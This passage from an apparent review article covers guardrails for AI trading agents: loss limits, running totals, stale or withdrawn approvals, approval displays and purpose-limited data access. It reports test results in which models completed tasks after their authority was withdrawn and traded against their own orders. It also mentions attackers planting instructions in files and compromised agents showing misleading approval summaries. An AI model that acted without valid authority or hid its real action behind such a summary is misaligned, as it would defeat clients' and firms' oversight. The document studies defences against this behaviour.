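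The researchers tested AgentCap with banking tools but not with a broker. A bigger problem for the firm in the example is that AgentCap's published policy language has no field for a maximum amount. A policy could limit the agent to one sale from the client's account, which would stop the sale from another account, but that one sale could be for 7,000 shares. The firm could also ask AgentCap to protect the quantity. But the agent calculates the figure of 700, which appears in neither the adviser's instruction nor the broker's reply, and the researchers do not explain how their check would treat a calculated number.

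### Trading limits that depend on evidence

Shajari's design limits amounts, and the limits can change while the agent is working. The user sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. The software works out how much of that permission is justified now, based on how well people have tested the agent and whether those tests apply to current conditions.

In the sample policy, the ceiling allows orders of up to $30,000 in Nvidia, Microsoft or Apple shares. No holding may exceed 25% of the portfolio, the agent may not lose more than 3% in a day, and a person must approve any order above $20,000. Under the policy, the agent's test results apply only if the market is normal or somewhat volatile, the agent uses the tested model, and its market data is no more than 30 seconds old.

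At the start of the main experiment, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000, well below the ceiling. Shajari then changed the market to a condition the agent's tests had not covered. The test results were still genuine but no longer applied, so the software cut the maximum order to $1,000 and withdrew permission for live trading. The agent could only propose orders for a practice account, and a person had to approve them. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the earlier permission.

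Shajari repeated the change with a policy for someone willing to take more risk. This policy cut the maximum to $5,000 and let the agent continue trading live. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the policy. Someone still has to choose the numbers, and the design includes no method for doing so.

Other tests checked that the software refused an options order and an unlisted action, reduced the agent's permission when someone replaced its model, and ignored a change to a dashboard's colour theme. In one test, the software approved an order, but the market condition changed before the agent tried to use the approval. The gateway rejected the order before it reached the broker.

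Shajari built the prototype on an open-source trading project and tested it with a simulated broker, so the 48 tests for the trading policy provide evidence about the program's logic but very little about live trading. Shajari also told the software when the market had become abnormal. A firm would need another system to detect that, and if that system reacted late, the agent would keep its higher limit in the meantime.

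The example would also need different settings, because the correct sale of $70,000 is above the sample ceiling. The policy can require approval from one or two people, but the sample does not specify who they are, so the firm would have to add that one of them must be the client.

### Why a limit on order size may not limit the loss

The order-size limits so far are easy to understand when an agent buys shares without borrowing, because if it spends $1,000, it can lose at most $1,000. But a small options order can create a large obligation.

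A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price, called the strike. US equity options normally cover 100 shares. Suppose an agent sells one call with a strike of $105 and receives $200. If the stock ends at $150, the agent must sell shares worth $15,000 for $10,500. After counting the $200, it loses $4,300.

The agent can limit this loss by also buying a call with a strike of $110. If that costs $80, it keeps $120 from the two trades. Above $110, any further loss on the call it sold is matched by a gain on the one it bought. The most it can lose is therefore:

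(110 − 105) × 100 − (200 − 80) = $380

| Stock price at expiry | Result of selling the 105 call alone | Result of also buying the 110 call |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200 gain | $120 gain |
| $110 | $300 loss | $380 loss |
| $150 | $4,300 loss | $380 loss |
| $200 | $9,300 loss | $380 loss |

A cap of $1,000 per order would allow the agent to sell the 105 call alone, because the order is worth only $200. The possible loss has no limit, since the stock can keep rising. An agent might even choose this trade, because it earns $80 more whenever the stock stays below $105.

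Wang and Saxena give a similar example with put options, where leaving out the protective purchase raises the maximum loss from $400 to $9,900. They point out that the agent's view of the stock is the same in both cases. A check that covers only whether the agent is buying or selling, and how much, would miss the change.

To cap the loss, the check has to calculate the worst outcome for the whole position. Selling a call is much less dangerous if the account already holds 100 of the shares, because the client can deliver those. If the agent sends the two halves of a trade as separate orders, the check should require the protective purchase first. Otherwise the agent could sell the 105 call and then fail to buy the protective call.

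### What options-trading agents enforce

In October 2026, Wang and Saxena published the first systematic count of how many options-trading agents have limits of this kind. They screened 765 projects on GitHub, along with brokers' documentation and academic papers, and found 215 relevant projects and 8 interfaces that brokers offer to agents.

They examined 26 systems in detail: all 8 broker interfaces, 2 academic systems, the 7 open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars, and 9 less popular projects chosen to cover a range of designs. For each system, they recorded whether each of 18 safeguards was enforced by software outside the model, depended on the model, or was not mentioned in the documentation.

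| Finding | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Enforce some limit on orders outside the model | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss before a trade | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Can trade without a compulsory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can sell an option or share with nothing to cover it | 14 of 26 |
| Can reach an unlimited loss | 13 of 26 |
| Verify where their text comes from, or cross-check market data | 0 of 26 |

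As in the example above, the gap between 10 and 4 arises because most of the systems with a limit restrict something other than the maximum loss.

The percentages are not a reliable estimate for options agents in general, because the researchers chose some systems for variety and 60% of the 215 projects appeared in the two weeks around a single programming competition. Many are probably experiments that nobody uses with real money. The figures for brokers are more worrying, because the researchers included every broker interface they found, and 6 of the 8 allow an unlimited loss.

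Wang and Saxena also relied on public code and documents, so "can reach" refers to what these permit. A broker may have unpublished safeguards, and the result can depend on the customer's account. At tastytrade, for instance, an agent can sell uncovered options only if the customer has permission.

Documentation can also be inconsistent. Robinhood has announced that agents can trade options for all its US customers, though its product page left this unclear. According to Wang and Saxena, one of its support articles describes agents as only buying options, while the description of its order tool also allows some sales covered by shares, cash or another option. Neither document permits uncovered sales. The researchers used the tool's description, which is reasonable because agents work from it.

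One recommendation is for brokers to restrict agents to trades with a known maximum loss, calculate that loss before accepting an order, and enforce a loss limit outside the model. These controls work even if nobody notices that an attacker has influenced the agent, but they do not ensure that its trades are good. An attacker could still persuade the agent to buy an option that expires too early, and the agent would lose the full price of the option while staying within its limit.

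### When the written rule is wrong

All of these designs require someone to translate a rule from ordinary language into a form that software can apply. If that person makes a mistake, the software will repeat it every time it applies the rule.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes making these checks mathematically certain. Compliance staff would write rules in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Harmonic AI's Aristotle model would translate them into Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical statements and checking proofs. When an agent proposed a trade, the system would generate a statement that the trade satisfies the rules, and would block the order unless Lean verified a proof of that statement.

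Unlike a second language model reviewing each order, Lean gives the same answer every time, and clever wording in the agent's request does not affect it. Rashie expects the checks to be very fast, citing an average of 5 microseconds, but that figure comes from Amazon's Cedar, a system for ordinary access rules, not from a trading agent.

The proof establishes that the order satisfies the formal rule. It does not establish that the formal rule means what the firm intended. Consider two translations of the rule about a second sign-off:

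- this order ≤ $50,000, or a colleague has signed off
- today's earlier sales + this order ≤ $50,000, or a colleague has signed off

Lean would accept either version as a valid rule. With the version that looks only at the current order, Lean can prove that two $35,000 sales on the same day both comply without a sign-off. It cannot prove this for the second sale with the version that matches the firm's rule.

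Rashie argues that Aristotle can repair its own errors because Lean rejects faulty logic and reports what went wrong. That helps with contradictions and invalid steps, but the wrong version above has neither. Rashie acknowledges that translation is the system's main weakness, mostly because an attacker might manipulate it, but an accidental mistranslation could have the same effect.

Sometimes the English wording of a rule is ambiguous. "Available daily capital" could mean the amount the firm had in the morning or the amount it has left. If the firm started with $1 million and has $400,000 left, a 10% limit is either $100,000 or $40,000. A translator would have to choose one meaning, and the compliance officer might never learn that there was another.

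The proof also depends on the data the system supplies. If the broker's figure for earlier sales is out of date, Lean can correctly prove a statement about the wrong total. Rashie's claim that the design "directly" satisfies the SEC's Market Access Rule goes too far, because a proof also cannot show that the broker chose suitable limits.

A written policy still has an advantage over rules left in a prompt, where the model would have to interpret the same ambiguous English for every order, because the policy can be tested before anyone uses it. AgentCap's developers used a program that looks for conflicts between rules and found a customer-service policy whose requirements contradicted each other, so no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer. But some attacks got past AgentCap because the policy had not protected the argument that the attacker changed, and the program did not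 flag those omissions.

The firm can look for omissions by testing the policy on orders for which it already knows the right answer. Someone who understands the mandate, and preferably did not write the policy, should choose these orders. The two sales of $35,000 would be a good test, and so would a sale of exactly 500 shares. The firm should repeat the tests whenever it changes the policy, since a correction to one rule can break another.

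## Cumulative limits, changed conditions and human approval

The two $35,000 sales make a good test because neither order is wrong on its own. A gateway can apply every rule correctly to one order and still let through a trade that the firm or client would have stopped. Earlier orders may have used up part of a limit, the price or the client's approval may have changed since the check, or the person who approved the order may have seen something different from what the agent sent.

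### Keeping a running total

Suppose the firm requires a second sign-off above $50,000 a day, and the agent sells 350 shares of X at $100 in the morning and 350 more in the afternoon, with the client's approval each time. The agent may have split the sale to keep from pushing the price down, as traders often do with large orders, rather than to avoid the second sign-off.

The day's sales total under the firm's policy depends on what the gateway counts. Suppose a second agent at the firm works on the same account, raising cash for client withdrawals. The client has approved every order in this table.

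| Time | Event | Sold today | Open sell orders | Total with the new order | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The first agent asks to sell 350 shares | $0 | $0 | $35,000 | Allow |
| 10:05 | The second agent asks to sell 200 shares while the first order is still unfilled | $0 | $35,000 | $55,000 | Hold for sign-off |
| 10:20 | The broker has sold 100 shares of the first order, and the adviser cancels the rest | $10,000 | $0 | $30,000 | Allow the second agent's order |

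If the gateway counted only completed sales, the total at 10:05 would be $20,000 and the second order would go through. The two orders could then sell $55,000 of X with no sign-off. The total therefore needs to include:

- sales completed that day, including any that people made on the broker's website
- the unfilled part of every open sell order, whichever agent or person placed it
- orders the gateway has sent but the broker has not yet acknowledged.

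The same order can appear in both the broker's records and the gateway's, so the gateway needs an identifier for each order to avoid counting it twice.

Orders placed at the same time can also get past a cumulative limit. If both agents ask to sell $35,000 at the same instant, each check may read a total of zero and pass. To prevent this, the gateway can check an order and reserve its value in a single step, so that the next check starts from $35,000. It releases the reservation if the broker rejects the order or someone cancels it. This doesn't cover an order that the adviser places directly with the broker at the same moment, because only the broker sees both orders.

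A daily total also resets each morning. The agent could sell $35,000 of X at 3:50 one afternoon and another $35,000 the next morning without a sign-off on either day. If the firm wants to prevent this, it needs a second total for each instruction that covers all the days the agent takes to carry it out.

### TradeGauntlet's test of order controls

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared checks on single orders with a cap on an account's open orders. A language model traded from the one account under test on a simulated exchange with one security. Every 60 seconds of a 12-minute session, the model received the current prices, its open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any refused orders, and it replied with new orders.

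The per-order gate refused any order larger than twice the quantity normally available at the best price. It also refused orders that would spread the account's offers over more than two prices on one side, and orders that would trade against the account's own open orders. The aggregate gate did all of this and applied the same size limit to the total of the account's open orders on each side. The simulator's standard setting makes 10 lots (trading units) available at each price, so the limit is 20 lots. The per-order gate refuses a 60-lot order but accepts six 10-lot orders, while the aggregate gate refuses the third 10-lot order.

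The models' task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker, which means offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the difference in price. Some sessions added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran 240. Software raised an alert whenever it found one of four suspicious patterns.

Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task. In market making, every alert was for a self-match, in which the account buys from itself. Self-matches can give other traders a false impression of activity.

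| Model and prompt | Sessions with an alert, no gate | Sessions with an alert, aggregate gate | Lots traded on both sides, no gate | Lots traded on both sides, aggregate gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

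The gates were certain to remove these alerts because they refuse every order that would cause a self-match. The aggregate gate also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Of the gate's 89 refusals, 63 came from the limit on the number of prices and only 9 from the cap on combined orders. On the buying task, the cap lowered the share of the order that Haiku completed by 5 percentage points, from about 60%.

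With the reminder, Sonnet raised fewer alerts and traded about as much as before. Haiku traded 2.8 fewer lots per session, with no detectable reduction in its alerts, which were already rare.

No model in these sessions raised an alert by splitting orders, so the study provides little evidence of how often agents do this. Nandi and colleagues tested the cap on combined orders with a fixed script that placed six 10-lot orders at one price. The script raised an alert in all 40 sessions under the per-order gate and in none under the aggregate gate. The aggregate result was again certain in advance, because the cap was twice the normal quantity and an alert required three times the normal quantity. If a firm sees no alerts after installing a cap, it knows that the cap works, but not whether its surveillance would detect anything that got past the cap.

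The cap's effect on legitimate traders depends heavily on its level. With the cap at twice the normal quantity, a script that bought gradually on a schedule completed as much of its order as before. With the cap at the normal quantity, the script completed 20 percentage points less of its order, and a large market maker could barely trade at all.

These tests used a simulator with one account, so they did not cover totals shared by several agents. The models came from one developer, and Nandi and colleagues dropped the 7% to 8% of sessions in which a model gave an unreadable reply. An adviser's agent is more like the buyer, which caused no alerts, than the market maker.

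### When the price moves after approval

Suppose the client approves the sale of 700 shares of X at $100, and the price falls to $80 before the agent sends the order. Meeting the adviser's target of 5% now requires selling only 590 shares. If the gateway sends the approved order for 700, she keeps 500 shares worth $40,000, which is about 4.1% of her $976,000 account. If the agent changes the order to 590, the policy holds it because she has not approved that number.

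Approving a percentage would not solve the problem. Suppose the broker had a tool that sets a holding to a given percentage of the account. The call to set X to 5% would read the same at both prices, but it would sell 700 shares at one and 590 at the other. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for cases like this, where an approved call has a different effect because something has changed. It proposes software that does a trial run of a risky action first, so that the person can approve the result instead of the call.

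The client could instead approve the sale of 700 shares at $95 or more. The agent would send this as a limit order, which the broker can fill only at that price or higher. At $95, the sale would leave 4.8% of the account in X, which is close enough to the target for most purposes. If the price were $80, the broker would not sell, and the agent would have to ask the client to approve a sale of 590 shares. A limit order is useful because the broker keeps enforcing the price after the gateway's check.

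*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records which facts each permission depends on. When a fact such as an order's price changes, the software withdraws only the permissions that depend on it and asks for what is missing. In the paper's example, a traveller sets a $100 limit on a fare and the quote rises from $80 to $120. The software asks the traveller about the $20 excess, and a second passenger's booking stays approved. The software refuses, without asking, any action that breaks a business rule the user has no power to waive.

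In the client's case, the fall to $80 would cancel her approval of 700 shares but not the ban on derivatives or the choice of account. It would also remove the need for the colleague's sign-off, because 590 shares at $80 are worth $47,200. Wang and colleagues report that three models acted more safely and completed more tasks, but the tasks involved airlines and shops, and developers had to write down the dependencies first.

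### Withdrawn and expired approvals

An approval can also end while the price, the account and the order stay the same, for example when the client phones to say she has changed her mind. A gateway that rechecks only her holdings and the price will not detect this.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, argues that a system should check authority at the moment it makes a change permanent, and that a single approval must then be in force, cover the exact action and rest on facts that still hold. Suppose the client approves selling 700 shares at $100. The price falls to $80, and she approves the same sale at the new price but withdraws that second approval an hour later. A gateway that checked each condition separately could find that the first approval is still in force and that the second was given at the current price, and so send the order even though neither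 approval meets both conditions. Santos-Grueiro built this case to test the software and did not find it in a real product.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three AI agent products. In 12 of them, the software did something the approval had never covered. In the other 5, an approval could still be used after a relevant fact had changed.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice such changes themselves. Five models each worked on 18 tasks, and during a task someone withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The instructions allowed the model to complete the task only while the approval and its conditions still held. In some runs the model received no signal, in others a notice, and in others a tool for checking the status. The table gives the number of runs in which the model completed the task without authority and nothing outside the model stopped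 it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models, since no tool could have shown them a withdrawn approval. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through the tools they used to read records, and GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authority in 8 of those cases and Sonnet in 9. Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but a notice arrives too late if a client withdraws her approval after the model's last check.

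When the receiving service checked authority as part of making the change, no unauthorised changes went through. The design guaranteed this result because the service and the scoring used the same rule.

In the example, the firm keeps the approvals and the broker makes the trade, so no single system can check an approval and make the trade in one step. In Santos-Grueiro's design for such cases, the approval service issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for one exact action. The service that carries out the action uses up the reservation in the same step. The whole exchange typically took about 47 to 57 milliseconds in Santos-Grueiro's tests, but a broker would have to support it. Even then, a reservation can remain valid after the client withdraws approval, so a ten-second reservation could allow a sale up to about ten seconds later.

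Without the broker's help, the gateway can recheck everything just before it sends the order and send a cancellation if the client later withdraws approval, though the cancellation may reach the broker after the trade. An order that stays open overnight would outlast an approval that expires at the end of the day, so the agent should place an order that the broker cancels at the close.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) treats a withdrawal of authority as complete only when no action that depends on that authority can still take effect, including tasks the agent has delegated and messages in transit. For the firm, that means cancelling open orders and clearing queued ones. Staff shouldn't tell the client that the sale has stopped until the broker confirms the cancellation.

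Strict rechecking can block an approved action unnecessarily if the firm ties the approval to facts that don't matter. If the approval lapsed whenever anything in the account changed, a dividend payment would cancel it. Santos-Grueiro's tests produced several unnecessary refusals after a change to a field that the model had not read. Other changes to the account do matter. Suppose two tasks each propose selling 700 of a client's 1,200 shares, and the client approves both together. The first sale leaves 500 shares, so the second would sell 200 that she doesn't own. In a comparable test with two approved changes to one record, the agent software LangChain carried out the second change with all five models, although the first change had made the second's approval out of date. Santos-Grueiro's check blocked the second change every time.

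### Lost replies and duplicate orders

A network failure can leave the gateway unsure whether an order went through. As Wu and colleagues recognise in Vibe-Trading, the order's status is then unresolved, and sending it again could sell 1,400 shares. The running total and the approval should reflect this uncertainty too. A safe sequence would be:

1. Before sending the order, the gateway saves its identifier, marks the client's approval as used and adds $70,000 to the day's total.
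2. If no reply arrives, it leaves the approval and the total as they are.
3. It asks the broker for any order with that identifier.
4. If the broker has the order, the gateway records what happened, including any part of it that the broker has filled.
5. If the broker has no such order, the gateway waits until it knows that the original message can no longer arrive. Only then may it send one replacement.

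The last step is easy to overlook. A broker that finds no order at 10:01 may still receive the delayed message at 10:02. If the gateway has sent a replacement by then, the client sells twice.

The model can also cause a duplicate order. If the order tool times out and the model calls it again, simple software may give the second call a new identifier and treat it as a new order. Attaching the identifier to the approval avoids this. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software in which presenting the same approval twice never creates a second right to act. A relevant change in conditions also cancels the right. For example, if a company approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer permits the payment.

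### What the person sees

All these checks assume that the client understood what she approved. Many coding agents write the summary shown in the approval window themselves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that a compromised agent can show a harmless description and run something else. An ordinary mistake could have a similar effect. If the agent writes "Reduce X to the agreed 5%" and attaches an order for 7,000 shares, the client may approve the sentence without seeing the number of shares.

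Weng sets out four conditions for an approval that a person can rely on:

- Software outside the agent writes the description from the actual action.
- The description includes every fact that matters to security.
- The person reads it and replies through a channel that the agent can't write to or answer.
- The approval works only for that exact action.

The gateway in the example could meet these conditions by sending a message to the client's phone, through an app that the agent cannot reach:

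```
Sell 700 shares of X from account 0217
You hold 1,200 and will keep 500
Sell only at $95 or more each
Value at the current price: $70,000 (7% of your account)
Already sold today: $0
New debt or obligation from this order: none
This approval ends at today's market close
```

The gateway fills in every line from the order and the broker's records. Before sending the order, it checks that the order's code matches the approved one, as in Shajari's design. In tests, Weng's prototype refused all three swapped actions because their codes did not match.

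The line about obligations matters most for options. Wang and Saxena note that a person can compare a share price with a chart but can't check a claim about an option's volatility by eye. For an options trade, the message should therefore give the maximum loss for the whole position, as calculated by software. It would show $380 for the two-part call trade from the previous section, and an unlimited loss for the sale of the call alone.

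The line about earlier sales lets the person approving a sale take the running total into account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a person who approves actions one at a time can't see that the latest one completes something she had ruled out. It proposes showing her the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones. If the client were approving the afternoon's $35,000 sale, the message would show that $35,000 of X had already been sold that day.

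The client may want to change the order instead of rejecting it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a LangChain feature that lets a user approve, edit or reject an action. If she changes 700 to 600, the gateway should treat the edited order as a new one and apply all its rules again.

Weng tested the prototype on computer commands. It missed 10.0% of 1,330 known ways to misuse trusted programs. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, so a person would have faced constant interruptions. A gateway should be able to describe a share order far more reliably than a computer command, because the order has only a few fields with known meanings. But Weng assumed that the separate channel was secure without building it, and did not test whether people understand an accurate message.

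### Citigroup's basket order

A person can approve an error even when the message is accurate, as happened at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the field for the number of units. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

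| Control | Could the trader dismiss it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soft warnings in a pop-up | Yes | The trader overrode all of them |
| Hard blocks in the order system | No | They stopped $248 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing a total of about $196 billion | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Blocks in the execution system | No | They stopped seven more orders, leaving $189 billion |

The pop-up listed 711 messages, and the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The final confirmation was much clearer, giving a single total more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, but the trader still accepted it.

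An algorithm then began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small pieces over the day. While the algorithm was running, further controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The trader cancelled the rest at 9:10, 14 minutes after placing the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and several European indices had briefly dropped. The firm went on to lose $48 million. The monitoring team emailed colleagues about the incident 20 minutes after the cancellation.

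The FCA found that Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket, although the bank's New York desk had had one since 2013. The London desk did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each item, but the average item in the erroneous basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so the limit let most of the items through despite the absurd total. The two $35,000 sales are an example of the same problem on a much smaller scale.

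The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million for failures in its systems and controls. The PRA, which supervises the financial soundness of large UK firms, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

This is one incident, and the trader who confirmed the order had also made the mistake. Someone who had not entered the order might have noticed the total. The comparison between the two kinds of control is still strong, because the same trader faced both within minutes. The blocks stopped more than half of the basket before execution began, while the warnings, which the trader could dismiss, stopped none of it.

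### When to ask a person

There are still good reasons to ask the client for approval. Her mandate requires it, and she may know things that no system has recorded, such as her plan to give the shares to a charity. Asking her can also catch an order that breaks no written rule. For example, she might read that the mistaken sale of 900 shares would leave her with only 300, and object.

People become less careful when they see many requests. A personal blog, tianpan.co (2026), reports that Anthropic found users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, and that the company warned of approval fatigue. The figure is second-hand, and it doesn't by itself prove carelessness because most of the requests may have deserved approval. A better test would include some orders known to be wrong and count how many of those people approve. Neither Weng nor Santos-Grueiro ran such a test with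 real users.

In the example, the colleague who gives second sign-offs is more likely than any client to start approving trades without reading them. If each of the 400 clients approved two trades a month, no client would see enough messages to grow tired of them, but the firm would handle 800 trades a month, or about 40 each working day. If a quarter of those were large sales that needed a second sign-off, the colleague would review ten a day, nearly all of them correct.

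The firm can reduce the number of approval requests by letting software decide whatever can be checked exactly, and by rejecting orders that no one should be able to approve with a click. For example, the gateway could calculate the right sale from the adviser's instruction and reject any order that differs from it by more than 10%. If the right sale were 700 shares, the gateway would reject orders for 900 or 7,000 before the client saw them. To sell 900, the adviser would have to change the instruction first, and the client would then receive a new request.

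## Client records: what the agent may read and which text may direct it

The checks described so far mostly concern orders, which the gateway can hold until someone approves them. Reading client records needs its own rules because the agent has the information as soon as the database returns it. If the agent sells too many shares, the firm can buy them back at some cost, but it cannot make a client's tax number secret again after the wrong person has seen it.

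When an agent reads a record, the application adds the record to the model's context, the text the model receives before each reply. The context also holds the adviser's instruction and the results of earlier calls. Suppose the client's file has a note saying that she is getting divorced and plans to give some shares to a charity in December. The charity plan matters to the sale, but the agent could also copy the detail about the divorce, which probably doesn't matter, into a message to the broker. Any outside company that runs the model would receive the whole note. The note can also influence the agent's next call. The charity plan might lead the agent to ask whether the sale should wait, and a false instruction planted in the file might lead it to buy the wrong stock.

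The firm's only rule for reading, R1, keeps the agent out of other clients' records but lets it read everything in this client's file.

### Tables, rows and fields

Suppose the client database is one table with a row for each of 400 clients. Each row has ten fields: account number, name, adviser, email address, home address, tax number, income, holdings, mandate and notes. The adviser looks after 80 of the clients. To prepare the sale of X, the agent needs one client's account number, holdings, mandate and notes.

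| Permission | Values the agent can read |
|---|---|
| The whole table | 4,000 |
| Four fields in every row | 1,600 |
| All fields for the adviser's 80 clients | 800 |
| All fields for the task's client | 10 |
| Four fields for the task's client | 4 |

Many systems start at the top of this table. Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies*, which reproduces the manual for the database PostgreSQL, explains that a user with access to a table can by default read every row. Once an administrator switches on row security, normal queries return only the rows that a policy allows. PostgreSQL can also limit a user to certain columns, as Travers and Volkov (2019), in *Learning PostgreSQL 11*, show with a small example. The firm could combine the two:

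```sql
ALTER TABLE clients ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY task_client ON clients FOR SELECT
  USING (account = current_setting('app.task_account'));

GRANT SELECT (account, holdings, mandate, notes)
  ON clients TO trading_agent;
```

The setting `app.task_account` holds the account for the current task. The firm's software must set it, and the agent must not be able to send its own database commands, because any PostgreSQL user can change this kind of setting.

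Limits on which fields an agent can read matter because the agent may request more than it needs. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tests what agents acquire as well as what they disclose. In one of its healthcare tasks, the agent needs only two blood-test results. It can request them by name or use an asterisk to request the whole patient record, which includes a national identity number and a home address. If it requests the whole record, the test counts the extra data the tool returns as an exposure, even if the agent leaves that data out of its final answer.

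The firm must also identify which client the adviser means before it can apply a row limit. Suppose the adviser types "Garcia" and the firm has two clients of that name, one of them with another adviser. If the agent lists both and asks which one the adviser means, it reveals that the other adviser's Garcia is a client. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends applying the access rules before showing anyone the possible matches. It separates the check on the person or company from the checks on the business area and individual fields, and places all of them outside the language model.

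### Adding the purpose

Row and field permissions usually stay the same from one task to the next, but the data an agent needs changes. Suppose the adviser also uses the agent to address New Year letters to all 80 clients, which requires names and home addresses but no holdings. A fixed permission that covers both the sale and the letters would include six fields for 80 clients, or 480 values. If the permission depended on the purpose, the agent could read 4 values for the sale and 160 for the letters.

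Database researchers have long worked on limiting data use by purpose. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces the idea to Hippocratic databases, which label data with its permitted purposes at collection and filter each query against those labels. Byun and Li later arranged purposes in hierarchies, so that permission for client service could include sending letters. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, engineers have applied purpose limits to very large company databases by automatically generating a masked view of the data for each purpose.

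A purpose limit is only as reliable as the statement of purpose, which in AgentCap comes from the model. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, derive the purpose from the user's authenticated message instead. Their software turns the message into a short-lived certificate that lists which kinds of action, which records and which effects are permitted. If a user asks for a summary of recent records, the certificate permits reading and summarising, and the software hides the export tool and rejects any call to it. The certificate can reduce what the agent's credential allows but never add to it.

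The software can still misinterpret the message. In 306 trials with real models on invented tasks, no unsafe action was completed, but the software accepted authority that the request did not justify, at rates of 9% to 27% across the model runs. This excess authority appeared only in drafts that were never carried out. A stricter version removed the problem but prevented much of the useful work. A draft stage offers less protection for reading, because a read cannot be undone once the model has seen the record.

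### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

Millstone and colleagues combine these limits in a design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). "Out of band" means the rules travel through a channel the agent cannot read or change. The proxy between the agent and the database controls both the request and the reply.

Two policies apply to each call. The data owner, meaning the person responsible for the database, writes one that sets the most any agent may do. The other belongs to a particular agent and can only narrow the first. Suppose that the person who set up the trading agent gave it access to tax numbers by mistake:

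| | Data owner's policy | Trading agent's policy | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | The adviser's 80 clients | The task's client | The task's client |
| Fields | Account number, name, holdings, mandate, notes | Account number, holdings, mandate, notes, tax number | Account number, holdings, mandate, notes |
| Most rows per request | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The agent still gets no tax numbers, because a field must appear in both lists. Now suppose the agent asks for every field about every client who holds X:

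1. The platform running the agent attaches the agent's identity to the call. The model does not write this part, so it cannot claim to be a different agent.
2. Software called a connector translates the call into a typed request to read all fields in the client table for rows that include X.
3. The boundary decides whether to allow, hold or refuse the request. Here it allows a narrower version.
4. Before sending the query, the boundary adds a condition that the account must be 0217 and a limit of one row.
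5. The database returns the client's row with all ten fields.
6. The boundary checks the row against both policies again, in case the database ignored the condition. It then removes six fields and masks anything in the notes that looks like a tax number.
7. The agent receives the remaining four fields.

The boundary filters rows before it removes fields because a rule about rows may depend on a field the agent cannot see, such as the adviser's name. If the boundary refuses a request, it sends the agent a failure message without the reason, to keep the agent from passing on the contents of a restricted list.

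Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules does not affect the combined policy and that an agent's policy cannot expand what the data owner's policy permits. The proof assumes that every call passes through the boundary, that nobody can forge the agent's identity and that the connector describes the data correctly. Neither property protects client records if the data owner permits the wrong fields.

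An OBPE agent policy applies to an agent rather than to one instruction, and the published examples filter records by the caller's team. To limit a task's reads to account 0217, the firm's own software would have to supply the account as a trusted fact, as the gateway already does for orders.

The boundary also needs a description of each reply's structure to identify which part is the tax number. In a study cited by Millstone and colleagues, only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, about one in eight, declared the structure of their output. For the others, someone has to write a description and keep it up to date.

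### How OBPE performed

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on simulated copies of Jira, which companies use to track projects, and ServiceNow, which they use for IT support. They used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) and ran each of 71 tasks three times under 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. The primary comparison used 1,704 of these trials and measured what OBPE adds for an agent whose prompt already contains six rules about handling data.

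A trial counted as a trace failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or the agent made a forbidden change in the outside system. Software identified trace failures from the logs, and a language model judged whether the agent had done the task. A result was "safe and useful" if the agent did the permitted work without a trace failure and without disclosing protected facts by paraphrasing them.

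| Outcome | No rules or boundary | Rules in the prompt | Rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
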